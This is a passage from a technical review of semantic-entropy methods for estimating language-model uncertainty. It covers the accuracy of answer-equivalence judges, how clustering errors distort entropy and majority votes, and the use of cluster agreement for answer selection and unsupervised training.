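Li and Du also ran a test that changed only the memberships in their method. On Llama-3.2-1B, the average AUROC was 0.809 with partial memberships and 0.794 when each answer had to join one group. This is good evidence that partial memberships help, but the gain is smaller than the effect of tuning α. Increasing α from 0.2 to 2 raised the score from 0.781 to 0.809, and near α = 1 the score was 0.796, below semantic entropy's 0.801. Li and Du chose α = 2 based on results from the same datasets as in their main comparison.

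### What a user gives up

McCabe and colleagues argue that Kernel Language Entropy and SNNE are more accurate but harder to interpret. The example with three answers supports this, since a cluster share of 2/3 means that two of the three answers agree, while an SNNE of −1.90 means little by itself. Kernel Language Entropy is 0.73 for three identical answers and 0.15 for ten, even though neither set contains any disagreement. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the spectral count, since 1.3 can be read as slightly more than one meaning.

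A related problem is choosing the settings. Kernel Language Entropy requires a kernel, a time t and weights for the NLI labels, while SNNE requires a similarity measure and τ. Soft communities need a number of groups, α, a balance between embeddings and NLI, and a setting for how sharply to divide memberships. To narrow the choice of t, Nikitin and colleagues add edges to an artificial network, track how the entropy falls, and avoid values at which it collapses almost immediately. Defaults chosen this way did about as well as settings tuned on 100 labelled examples per dataset.

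Computing time is a weaker objection. Nguyen and colleagues call Kernel Language Entropy impractical at scale because the time its matrix operations take grows with the cube of the number of answers. But Hoche and colleagues found that with 20 answers it took only 0.03 seconds longer per question than semantic entropy, because the NLI model took nearly all the time in both methods.

Clusters also provide an answer to return, whereas these three scores only describe the whole set. To choose an answer, *Generating with Confidence* scores each one by its average similarity to all the samples, including itself. If the samples are "Paris", "Paris" and "a city in France", "Paris" scores 0.83 and "a city in France" scores 0.67. But if they are "Paris", "Lyon" and "a city in France", the vague answer scores highest, with 0.67 against 0.50 for each city, because it partly agrees with both. The user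 then gets an answer that doesn't identify the city.

### Is the comparison or the formula holding results back?

Nikitin et al. and Nguyen et al. improve the formula that turns similarities into a score, while Hoche et al. attribute the problem to the similarities themselves. *Generating with Confidence* had already found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than which of its graded formulas was used. In one example, a model gave ten mostly useless explanations of why the plague of Athens was so devastating. Few contradicted each other, so a spectral count based on the absence of contradiction was low, while one based on entailment was high.

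In Hoche and colleagues' results, replacing semantic entropy with Kernel Language Entropy raised the average AUROC by 0.067 with an NLI model but by only 0.030 with their trained encoder. With the encoder and the best threshold they tried, discrete semantic entropy came within 0.005 of Kernel Language Entropy. A user would not know that threshold in advance, so the practical benefit of a graded score may be that it avoids the worse results that a badly chosen threshold would give.

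A decisive experiment would use the same sampled answers and marking throughout and have people judge every pair of answers to a question twice, once as a yes or no and once by degree. Ten answers to each of 500 questions would give at most 22,500 pairs. Researchers would compute semantic entropy from the yes-or-no judgments and graded scores from the degrees, then repeat both with NLI models, encoders and language-model judges in place of people. If semantic entropy caught up with the graded scores only when people made the comparisons, the models' comparisons would be holding it back, whereas a remaining gap would mean that reducing similarity to yes or no discards useful information. Trying many formulas would take little extra work, since *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) already applies several to one shared set of similarities and combines the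 results into a single confidence score.

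## How often equivalence judgments are wrong and what the errors do

Several research groups have checked automatic equivalence judgments against human ones, and on short factual answers they mostly found accuracy above 90%. The figures are hard to compare because some are for pairs of answers and others are for whole groupings.

### Audits on short answers

When Kuhn and colleagues introduced bidirectional entailment clustering, they hand-labelled 300 samples from each of their two datasets for whether the answers meant the same. The NLI model agreed with the labels on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples and about 95% of the CoQA samples (95.5% in the main text, 95.3% in the appendix). With 300 labels per dataset, each figure can be off by about three percentage points either way, so chance could explain the gap between the datasets.

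The quality of the answers affects accuracy more. When the researchers labelled another 100 judgments, on CoQA answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5, accuracy was only 61%. Many of those answers were nonsense and may have had no clear meaning to compare, so the result is mainly a reason to be careful with sampling settings.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, ran a later audit with newer models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from Natural Questions ten times each, and a larger DeBERTa model clustered the answers. Claude 4.5 then checked whether each cluster held only one meaning and whether any meaning appeared in two clusters, and people reviewed its verdicts. The clustering was right 94% of the time. If that is 94 questions out of 100, the 95% interval runs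 from about 88% to 97%. Because the reviewers started from Claude's verdicts, they may have missed some of its mistakes.

The 92.7% and the 94% may describe very different error rates, because the first is measured per comparison and the second per question, and a question passes only if every answer is in the right cluster. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing and a judge has a 92.7% chance of getting each comparison right, independently of the others. The greedy algorithm then needs nine correct comparisons in a row, which happens 51% of the time (0.927⁹). To get 94% of such questions right, the judge would have to be right on 99.3% of comparisons.

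Accuracy on pairs also depends on how often the answers agree. If nine answers share a meaning and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so a judge that declares every pair equivalent scores 80% while missing the one answer that differs. An audit should therefore count false splits and false merges separately. Kuhn and colleagues give only the combined figure, while Lamb and colleagues report that most of the errors they found were false splits.

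The marks that researchers use to test uncertainty scores contain errors too. When Kuhn and colleagues checked their word-overlap marking by hand on 200 answers per dataset, it agreed with the human marks on 96% for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. Lamb and colleagues compared marking by word overlap with marking by mutual entailment on TriviaQA and found 91% agreement. Random marking errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If half the answers are right and the marking is wrong for a random fraction e of them, a true AUROC of A appears as

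0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5).

With e = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78. These errors also shrink the differences between methods, making it harder to see whether a better judge helps.

### Human labels for three kinds of clustering

McCabe and colleagues compared NLI models, language models and embeddings on the same answers. They built POTATO, a set of 131 questions, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, that each have several right answers. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

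The researchers then clustered the answers by mutual entailment, using GPT-4o-mini and a DeBERTa model separately. DeBERTa compared the answers without the question. They also clustered embeddings with DBSCAN, whose radius is the largest cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) allowed between neighbours, and with HDBSCAN, a related algorithm that needs no fixed radius.

Three measures compare a clustering with the human labels. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs on which the program and the person agree. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is

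TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)),

where TP counts the pairs that both put together, FP the pairs that only the program put together, and FN the pairs that only the person did. Normalised mutual information measures how much an answer's place in one grouping reveals about its place in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the questions whose answers had more than one meaning.

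| Clustering | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

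DeBERTa scores highest on pairwise agreement, embeddings on the Fowlkes–Mallows index and GPT-4o-mini on mutual information. The three approaches' best results are close on the first two measures, so this comparison gives no strong reason to prefer any one approach.

The radius matters much more. Increasing it from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27 but lowers the Fowlkes–Mallows index only from 0.86 to 0.79. The index penalizes oversized clusters only slightly. If nine answers share a meaning and one differs, putting all ten in one cluster gives an index of 36/√(45 × 36) = 0.89 and a pairwise agreement of 0.80. Mutual information is 0, because a single cluster doesn't separate the differing answer from the rest. Mutual information is the more relevant check for anyone computing entropy, since a single cluster always has an entropy of zero.

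A radius of 0.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85, which is within the range of 0.75 to 0.95 that researchers have used as thresholds with other encoders. Only the human labels show that it fails here. The failure is consistent with the high similarities that Hoche and colleagues measured between contradictory answers. The comparison is limited to one person's labels and one answering model, and questions with many right answers produce more distinct meanings than most trivia questions would.

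### Splits that are errors for one purpose only

In the BSkyB example from Farquhar and colleagues, the program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". Of the three samples they list, one gives the year and two give the full date. The discrete semantic entropy of these three is 0.64 nats if the program separates the two forms and 0 if a matching year is enough to group them. String entropy happened to classify the answer correctly, as not a confabulation. The reference answer gave only the year, so a full date in 1998 could be marked correct and still be clustered as a different answer.

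This ambiguity also affects audits. One labeller might ask whether two answers give the same information, while another might ask whether they would satisfy the same user. The same NLI model output would look accurate to the first labeller and faulty to the second. Farquhar and colleagues similarly conclude that clustering needs context and judgment in subtle cases.

Refusals caused most of the errors that Lamb and colleagues found. They all amounted to "I don't know", but some added remarks or hedges, and the NLI model put them in separate clusters. This does little harm in a program that warns about unreliable answers, because the high entropy flags a question that the model could not answer anyway. It can do serious harm in a vote. If six of ten samples are refusals with different wordings and the other four are "Sydney", a program that puts each refusal in its own cluster returns Sydney,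 although most of the samples gave no answer.

### Programs that read alike but behave differently

NLI models learn from pairs of ordinary sentences and do much worse on code. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. For each problem, each model wrote one program by greedy decoding and ten by sampling. On over 80% of the Python and SQL problems, an NLI model put all 11 programs in a single cluster.

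Instead of using the entailment test, the researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. They call the entropy of the resulting clusters functional entropy. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models for entropy and for a plain count of clusters.

| Language | NLI clusters | Clusters by judged behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
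| Java | 0.48–0.56 | 0.62–0.70 |
| SQL | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

The NLI model's output still had some value. When Bouchard and colleagues skipped clustering and averaged the model's probabilities that the samples did not contradict the original program, AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. Reducing the probabilities to labels had discarded most of the useful information, which supports keeping degrees of similarity when using a judge outside its usual material.

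Gemini read the programs without running them to judge whether they behaved alike. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide this correctly in every case. To check Gemini's verdicts, the researchers ran the code from the most and least accurate answering models. For Python, they used 444 problems on which they could compare outputs directly.

| Code | Answering model | Clusters whose members gave the same results | Equivalent programs outside their main cluster |
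|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python | GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| SQL | GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The judge rarely merged programs that behaved differently, but it often split programs that behaved alike. The SQL figures are rougher because the researchers could check only whether each query passed or failed. Two failing queries may fail in different ways, so some clusters that look correct may contain false merges. The split rates are upper limits for both languages, since two programs can agree on every available test and still differ on some other input.

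Despite these splits, functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini on SQL, the highest of the five models. False splits raise the entropy on questions that the model answers correctly, but AUROC stays high as long as entropy is even higher on the questions it gets wrong. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did about as well as the original judge, while using GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered AUROC by up to 0.07.

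Bouchard and colleagues consider false merges the more serious error, because a false merge makes wrong code look reliable, while a false split only overstates the uncertainty. That is right for a program that warns about errors, but false splits are more serious in one that chooses an answer by vote.

### Errors in the Canberra vote

A few mistakes can substantially change the clusters for the ten answers about Australia. In the table, a false split separates one of the three Canberra wordings from the other two.

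| Error | Cluster sizes | Largest share | Entropy (nats) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | Canberra |
| One false split | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.28 | Canberra |
| Two false splits | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.3 | 1.56 | Sydney |
| Canberra merged with Sydney | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | Mixed cluster |
| Sydney merged with Melbourne | 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Canberra |

After one false split, Canberra still wins by a single vote. A second false split makes Sydney the winner, the same result as counting identical strings without clustering.

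Merging Canberra with Sydney makes the answers look almost unanimous, although four of the ten are wrong. A program that returns a random member of the winning cluster would then answer Sydney one time in three. Merging Sydney with Melbourne lowers the entropy but changes neither the winner nor its share. The damage depends on which answers an error affects and how close the vote was, and an average error rate doesn't account for either.

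Sampling too few answers also causes error. McCabe and colleagues found that discrete semantic entropy from small samples was usually lower than semantic entropy from 100 samples, because ten answers often miss the rarer meanings. False splits raise the entropy, so the two errors can partly cancel. A more accurate judge could then move the computed entropy further from its true value.

Correcting for missed meanings can also magnify false splits. One of the corrections that McCabe and colleagues use is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists apply to unseen species. For n answers in k clusters, of which f₁ contain a single answer, it puts the total number of meanings at

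kn / (n − f₁).

The correct Canberra clusters give an estimate of 3 × 10/9 = 3.3 meanings. If one Canberra answer is wrongly placed in its own cluster, the sizes become 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the estimate rises to 4 × 10/8 = 5. This one mistake adds 1.7 meanings because the formula uses lone answers to estimate how many meanings remain unseen. McCabe and colleagues took the clusters as given in their main experiments and acknowledge that frequent false splits could make the final estimate too high.

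### Order and the rule for joining clusters

Errors also break transitivity, so the clusters can depend on the order of the answers, as they did for the river lengths. Under the lenient rule from the biography experiment, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", but the two full dates do not match each other.

Suppose three samples give the October date, three give the March date and two give only the year, and the greedy algorithm clusters them. If an October date comes first, the two year-only answers join its cluster and October wins by five votes to three. If a March date comes first, March wins five to three. If a year-only answer comes first, all eight answers go into one cluster. With the same eight samples in random order, these three outcomes have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

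It is less clear how often the order of the samples changes the result in practice. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged the problem but found on inspection that most matches were clear-cut. Bouchard and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the samples ten times on 100 problems for each of four combinations of language and model. The AUROC of functional entropy varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between shuffles. Order cannot affect a score that only counts how many samples match the original program, but the AUROC of that score still varied by 0.02 to 0.06 because Gemini, the judge, did not always repeat its verdicts. Order therefore had no clear effect beyond the judge's inconsistency.

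Comparing all the pairs removes the dependence on order, but which errors matter then depends on the linkage. Suppose a judge wrongly matches 5% of the pairs that differ and misses 5% of the pairs that match, each independently. Six Canberra answers and three Sydney answers make 18 mixed pairs. If any match joins two clusters, Canberra and Sydney stay apart only when the judge gets all 18 right. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁸, or 40%, so the clusters merge 60% of the time. With a false-match rate of 1%, they still merge 17% of the time.

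Requiring every pair in a cluster to match has the opposite weakness, because one missed match is enough to break up the cluster. The six Canberra answers form 15 pairs, and the judge misses at least one of them 54% of the time. Average linkage is much more robust to independent errors. If two clusters merge only when at least half of the pairs between them match, merging Canberra and Sydney would take nine false matches out of 18, which almost never happens.

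The greedy algorithm falls in between. If a Canberra answer comes first, at least one Sydney answer wrongly joins its cluster 14% of the time, and at least one other Canberra answer fails to join 23% of the time. Each mistake usually moves a single vote rather than a whole cluster.

These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic here. The ten answers contain only three Canberra wordings and one Sydney wording, so a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same strings makes three distinct comparisons between the two cities, not 18. The chance that at least one false match joins the clusters falls to 14%. But each mistake then produces six false matches, and averaging over pairs gives less protection when they share an error. If a judge confuses two meanings in every wording, no rule for joining clusters can separate them.

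### Estimating entropy from a weak judge

Given a judge's error rates, a program can correct some results without forming clusters. Suppose again that the judge matches 95% of the pairs that share a meaning and 5% of those that don't. If a fraction c of all pairs really match, the judge will on average match a fraction

r = 0.95c + 0.05(1 − c),

so c = (r − 0.05)/0.90. In the Canberra example, 18 of the 45 pairs match. The judge would match about 41% of them, and the formula turns this back into 40%.

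The fraction of matching pairs does not determine the entropy. If a model gives three meanings probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two random answers match 46% of the time and the entropy is 0.90 nats. With probabilities of 0.478, 0.478 and 0.044, they also match 46% of the time, but the entropy is 0.84 nats. To tell such cases apart, a program has to examine groups of three or more answers, for example by measuring how often one answer matches two others.

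Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, ask how well any method could estimate semantic entropy with a very weak judge. In their model, each of n answers has one of three meanings, and the judge compares every pair. The probability that it declares a match depends only on the two meanings, and the estimation method is given these probabilities. The probabilities differ by amounts of order Δ, which shrinks fast enough that nΔ² approaches zero as n grows. No method can then reliably tell which answers share a meaning, but it may still be possible to estimate the entropy from averages over many small groups of answers.

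A minimax rate describes the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. The table gives the rates up to a constant factor. The middle two rows come from earlier papers by Yu and Liu.

| What the judge gets wrong | Squared error | Estimation fails unless Δ shrinks more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the meanings are visible | 1/n | no limit |
| The same error rates for all meanings | 1/(n^(3/2) Δ²) | n^(−3/4) |
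| True matches are harder to recognise for some meanings | 1/(n Δ^(8/5)) | n^(−5/8) |
| False matches are also more likely for some pairs of meanings | 1/(n^(4/3) Δ²) | n^(−2/3) or n^(−5/8), depending on the judge |

Suppose the gap Δ shrinks as n^(−0.6), so a sample ten times as large comes with a gap about four times smaller. The squared error then falls by a factor of 2.0 if the judge's errors are uniform. It falls by a factor of only 1.1 if true matches are harder to recognise for some meanings, and by 1.4 if the false-match rate also varies between pairs. If the meanings were visible, it would fall by a factor of ten.

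Uneven errors can also make the entropy impossible to estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that for some judges, two sets of probabilities with different entropies give the same averages over the groups of up to four answers that their method uses. The two sets can be distinguished only with groups of five, whose averages are noisier. If Δ shrinks too quickly, no method can estimate the entropy for such a judge, however many answers it gets.

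The judges in the audits are far from this regime. With match rates of 95% for pairs that share a meaning and 5% for pairs that don't, the gap Δ is 0.90, so ten answers give nΔ² = 8.1, while the theory requires a value close to zero. Lowering it to 0.1 would take match rates of 55% and 45%, which are close to chance. The nearest real case is the 61% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues measured at high temperature. If that accuracy applied equally to both kinds of pair, Δ would be 0.22 and nΔ² would be 0.48.

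The theory's other assumptions are just as unrealistic. It treats errors on different pairs as independent once the meanings are fixed, but real judges tend to repeat a mistake when the same wordings recur. It also requires the false-match rate for every pair of meanings, which an audit that reports only overall accuracy does not provide. The theory's rates therefore cannot serve as error bars for a judge that is about 95% accurate. They are still a reason to measure errors separately for different kinds of pairs, since two judges with the same average accuracy can differ in how informative their verdicts are.

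### A test of which method errs least

Researchers could extend the POTATO comparison into a decisive test by sampling answers from several current models, covering short facts, full sentences with extra details, dates, refusals and code. Before anyone labels the answers, the researchers would write a rule for each question on how much detail has to match. Separating "1998" from "1 October 1998" would then count as an error only if the rule says the two answers match. Two people would label every pair of answers without knowing which answers are right, and their disagreements would show how much accuracy to expect from any judge.

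NLI models, language-model judges and encoders would then cluster the same answers, with any thresholds tuned beforehand on separate questions. For each method, the researchers should report the rate of false splits among matching pairs and of false merges among non-matching pairs, separately for right and wrong answers. The separate rates would show whether any judge's AUROC depends on splitting up wrong answers.

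Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing audits. If each method judged separate pairs, it would need about 2,300 non-matching pairs per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-merge rate of 1% from one of 2% at the 5% significance level. It would need fewer if the methods judged the same pairs. The pairs would also have to come from many questions, because answers to the same question can share a mistake.

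The last step would be to replace each method's clusters with the human ones and measure how often the winning answer changes and how much the entropy changes. If one method had the fewest errors of both kinds on every type of answer, it would be the best choice. If one method made fewer false splits and another made fewer false merges, the first would be better for deciding close votes and the second for warning about unreliable answers.

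## Whether to return the answer from the largest cluster

Once a program has clustered the samples, it still has to return one answer. It usually returns a member of the largest cluster.

### Choices within the rule

The largest cluster can be chosen by counting its answers or by weighting each answer by the model's probability for it. Wang and colleagues found that a plain count did as well as weighting. Weighting can even pick the wrong cluster, because a probable string already appears in more samples, so its probability is counted twice. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, divided equally among six wordings, and Sydney 0.4 in a single wording. On average, ten samples will contain six Canberra answers and four Sydney answers. Weighting gives Canberra 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 and Sydney 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Adding the probability of each distinct string only once gives 0.6 against 0.4,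 provided that every wording appears in the sample.

Clusters can also tie. If two meanings have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, ten samples split five to five 20% of the time. Ahmed and Elafifi choose the tied cluster with the lower label. When there are only two meanings, breaking ties at random makes ten samples exactly as accurate as nine.

The program must then pick one member to represent the cluster. If every member has the same meaning, this choice affects only the answer's wording and detail, but in a mixed cluster it can change the meaning. If the judge wrongly merges the Canberra and Sydney answers, the most frequent string is "Sydney", which appears three times while each Canberra wording appears twice. The first member, however, is more likely to be a Canberra answer. Ahmed and Elafifi return the most frequent final answer for maths and the medoid for text. Ontalvilla and colleagues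 return the member nearest the cluster's centroid, the average of its vectors. If the vectors have length 1, the medoid is also the member nearest the centroid, because an answer's similarity to the centroid is proportional to its average similarity to the members.

The last choice is whether to compare whole responses or only final answers. Ontalvilla and colleagues tried both on MATH-500 and used a language model to grade the results. The table gives accuracy in percent.

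| Model | Samples | One answer | Clusters of whole responses | Clusters of final answers | Exact-match voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 256 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 71.9 |
| Llama 70B | 256 | 70.0 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 8B | 128 | 84.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 128 | 86.6 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 93.2 |

Clustering whole responses did worst because their embeddings also reflect the reasoning. Exact matching did best by a small margin on three of the four models, so embeddings don't help here if a parser can extract the answer and there are many samples. With only four samples, clustering final answers scored higher than exact matching, at 60.1% versus 58.2% for Llama 8B and 87.7% versus 86.4% for Qwen 8B.

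### When a vote beats a single answer

Voting helps if the right meaning is the model's most probable one. With two meanings and an odd number of samples n, a right meaning of probability p wins with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The first two rows of the table below use this formula. In the third, the right meaning still has a probability of 0.6, but the judge always splits it into two clusters of 0.3 each. Ties go to a random cluster.

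| Probabilities of the clusters | Right with one sample | Right with 9 | Right with 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 0.6, wrong 0.4 | 60% | 73% | 85% |
| Right 0.4, wrong 0.6 | 40% | 27% | 15% |
| Right 0.3 and 0.3, wrong 0.4 | 60% | 51% | 41% |

In the third row, the model is right more often than not, yet voting is less accurate than taking a single sample. Extra samples make this worse, because they make the wrong cluster more likely to be the largest of the three. They would help if the judge split the right meaning only occasionally. A consistent false split harms the vote as much as a model that prefers the wrong answer, and the user can't tell from the votes which one is the cause.

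### Gains on maths, code and text

Ahmed and Elafifi tested the rule on three small models with up to 64 samples per question. They used 50 MATH-500 problems, 80 questions with long answers, and 120 open-ended prompts such as requests for advice or creative writing. GPT-4o-mini scored the text from 1 to 10. The table shows averages over two runs, using the number of samples that worked best, which makes voting look slightly better than it is.

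| Model | Maths, one answer | Maths, largest cluster | Open-ended, one answer | Open-ended, largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

In a larger test on 200 maths problems, Qwen's accuracy rose from 59% to 67.5% with 32 samples, and the 95% interval for the gain was 4 to 13 points. The first model's gain on open-ended questions was distinguishable from zero only with 64 samples, and its long answers showed no clear gain at any number of samples.

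The open-ended answers hardly differed. For Qwen, the largest cluster held a median of 97% of eight samples, so there was almost nothing to vote on. The model opened all 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" in the same way and varied only the factors it listed. For the version of Qwen without instruction training, the largest cluster held a median of 38%. Ahmed and Elafifi tried to restore variety by raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, but this lowered the quality of single answers by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17. Their figures may overstate how similar the answers were, since embeddings of full responses can put answers with the same template but different content in one cluster.

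Code and summaries vary more in wording, so exact matching is of little use for either. Ontalvilla and colleagues drew up to 256 samples per task from a pool of 512 and averaged the results over 50 random draws. On HumanEval, where unit tests check short Python programs, choosing from the largest cluster raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 66.0% to 70.1% and Qwen 8B's from 83.5% to 88.1%. Llama 70B's accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.1% at 64 samples, then fell to 80.6% at 256. For news summaries, they measured word overlap with a reference summary on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was 0.8 points for Llama 8B, 0.4 for Qwen 8B and zero for Qwen 32B.

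Universal Self-Consistency, which asks the model to pick the most consistent sample, did better than clustering with few samples and worse with many. On HumanEval with Llama 8B, it scored 70.0% against 68.7% for clustering with eight samples, but 67.5% against 70.1% with 128. Samples in a long list are probably hard for the model to compare, and 256 samples do not fit in its context.

### Learning which answers agree

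Those experiments used general encoders. Oh and Lee (2025) instead trained the answering model to produce its own vectors for comparison, in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*. They append six special tokens to each finished response and average the model's internal vectors for those tokens. Training changes only the special tokens' embeddings, so that responses with the same final answer get similar vectors and responses with different answers get dissimilar ones. The method adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

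The method skips explicit clusters and scores each response i by its similarity Sᵢⱼ to the other N − 1:

wᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ exp(Sᵢⱼ/0.5), summed over every j other than i.

The exponential favours a response with several close matches over one that is vaguely similar to everything. Suppose one response has a similarity of 0.9 to four others, 0.5 to one and 0 to the remaining four, while a vaguer response has 0.5 to all nine. The vaguer response has the higher plain average, 0.50 to 0.46, but the first has the higher exponential score, 3.4 to 2.7. An optional step estimates the size of the majority by finding the point at which adding one more neighbour causes the biggest drop in average similarity, and excludes all neighbours beyond it.

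Oh and Lee took ten samples per question on six short-answer tests. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and questions | One answer | Exact-match voting | Learned vectors | With estimated majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of six | 64.3 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 62.4 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, average of six | 74.0 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
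| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 48.1 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, average of six | 81.4 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.4 |

The averages are nearly equal partly because three of the six tests are multiple choice, where exact matching makes no false splits. On TriviaQA, where wording can vary, the learned vectors beat exact matching with Llama-3.1-8B, tied with another model and trailed slightly with Qwen3-8B. Some of the training data came from TriviaQA, so the gain may not carry over fully to other trivia. The vectors had no training on code, but accuracy on HumanEval still rose from 54.5% to 57.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. It did not change for the 70B model.

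### Does the gain come from clustering?

Choosing a typical answer might help even without clusters. To test this, Ontalvilla and colleagues picked the response nearest the average of all the samples' vectors. With Llama 8B and 256 samples on MATH-500, this scored 63.9%, the same as picking from the largest cluster. With Qwen 8B, the central response scored only 85.3%, compared with 89.9% for clustering and 84.5% for a single answer, although they describe the two rules as nearly equivalent. Clustering therefore accounts for most of the gain over a single answer with Qwen and none of it with Llama. The response farthest from the average did much worse, scoring 30.0% with Llama and 74.7% with Qwen.

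In Ahmed and Elafifi's experiments, the central answer of the largest cluster scored only 0.03 points higher than the central answer of all 64 open-ended samples, a difference within the margin of error. On maths, clustering and a plain vote over the extracted answers both got 74%. Clustering should make little difference when the largest cluster contains nearly all the samples or when the final answers are already easy to match.

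The quality of the vectors matters more. When Oh and Lee kept their selection rule but replaced their vectors with those of a standard sentence encoder, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH fell from 52.6% to 43.9%. A single answer scored 39.4%. Training that encoder on the same pairs of responses raised the accuracy to 50.4%. On TriviaQA, the trained encoder scored 74.4%, slightly above the learned tokens.

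Choosing the majority answer more often doesn't always make a method more accurate, because the majority can be wrong. Oh and Lee measured how often each method's choice belonged to the most common answer among the ten, using GPT-4.1 to identify that answer for long responses. On TruthfulQA with the 70B model, their method chose a majority answer 94.1% of the time, and 48.8% of its choices were true. Universal Self-Consistency chose a majority answer less often, 86.5% of the time, but 50.6% of its choices were true. The judging model may sometimes identify a correct minority answer, which no rule based purely on votes can do.

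### Agreement as a training signal

The same votes can train a model when nobody knows the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a program gives each sampled answer a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward normally depends on a reference answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use the cluster share instead, in a method they call EMPO. They subtract the average reward r̄ for the question and divide by the standard deviation s:

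Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s.

In the Canberra example, the six Canberra answers each get a reward of 0.6, the three Sydney answers 0.3 and the Melbourne answer 0.1. The average is 0.46 and the standard deviation 0.18, so the adjusted rewards are 0.78, −0.89 and −2.0. Training then shifts probability towards Canberra and lowers the semantic entropy. If Sydney had six votes and Canberra three, training would shift probability towards Sydney instead.

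Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 maths questions, using seven samples per question and matching final answers by rule. Its average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% when the rewards came from reference answers. For questions with free-form answers, they used 12 samples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge whether answers were equivalent. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% when trained with reference answers.

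Much of that second gain may come from the model making better use of what it already knew, since putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model to 46.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that, with enough attempts at each maths problem, the original model solved as many as the trained ones. They conclude that training mainly teaches the model to select reasoning it could already produce.

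Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, instead use the largest cluster to discard outliers. They draw 64 samples, keep the largest cluster, and score each member by its average similarity to the rest. The highest-scoring member becomes the preferred answer for preference training, and the lowest-scoring member becomes the rejected one. They tested this on summarisation and translation into English, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly every score improved. For translation from German, word overlap with the reference translations rose from 16.4 to 20.2 for the largest Qwen model, but only from 20.2 to 20.8 for the largest Llama.

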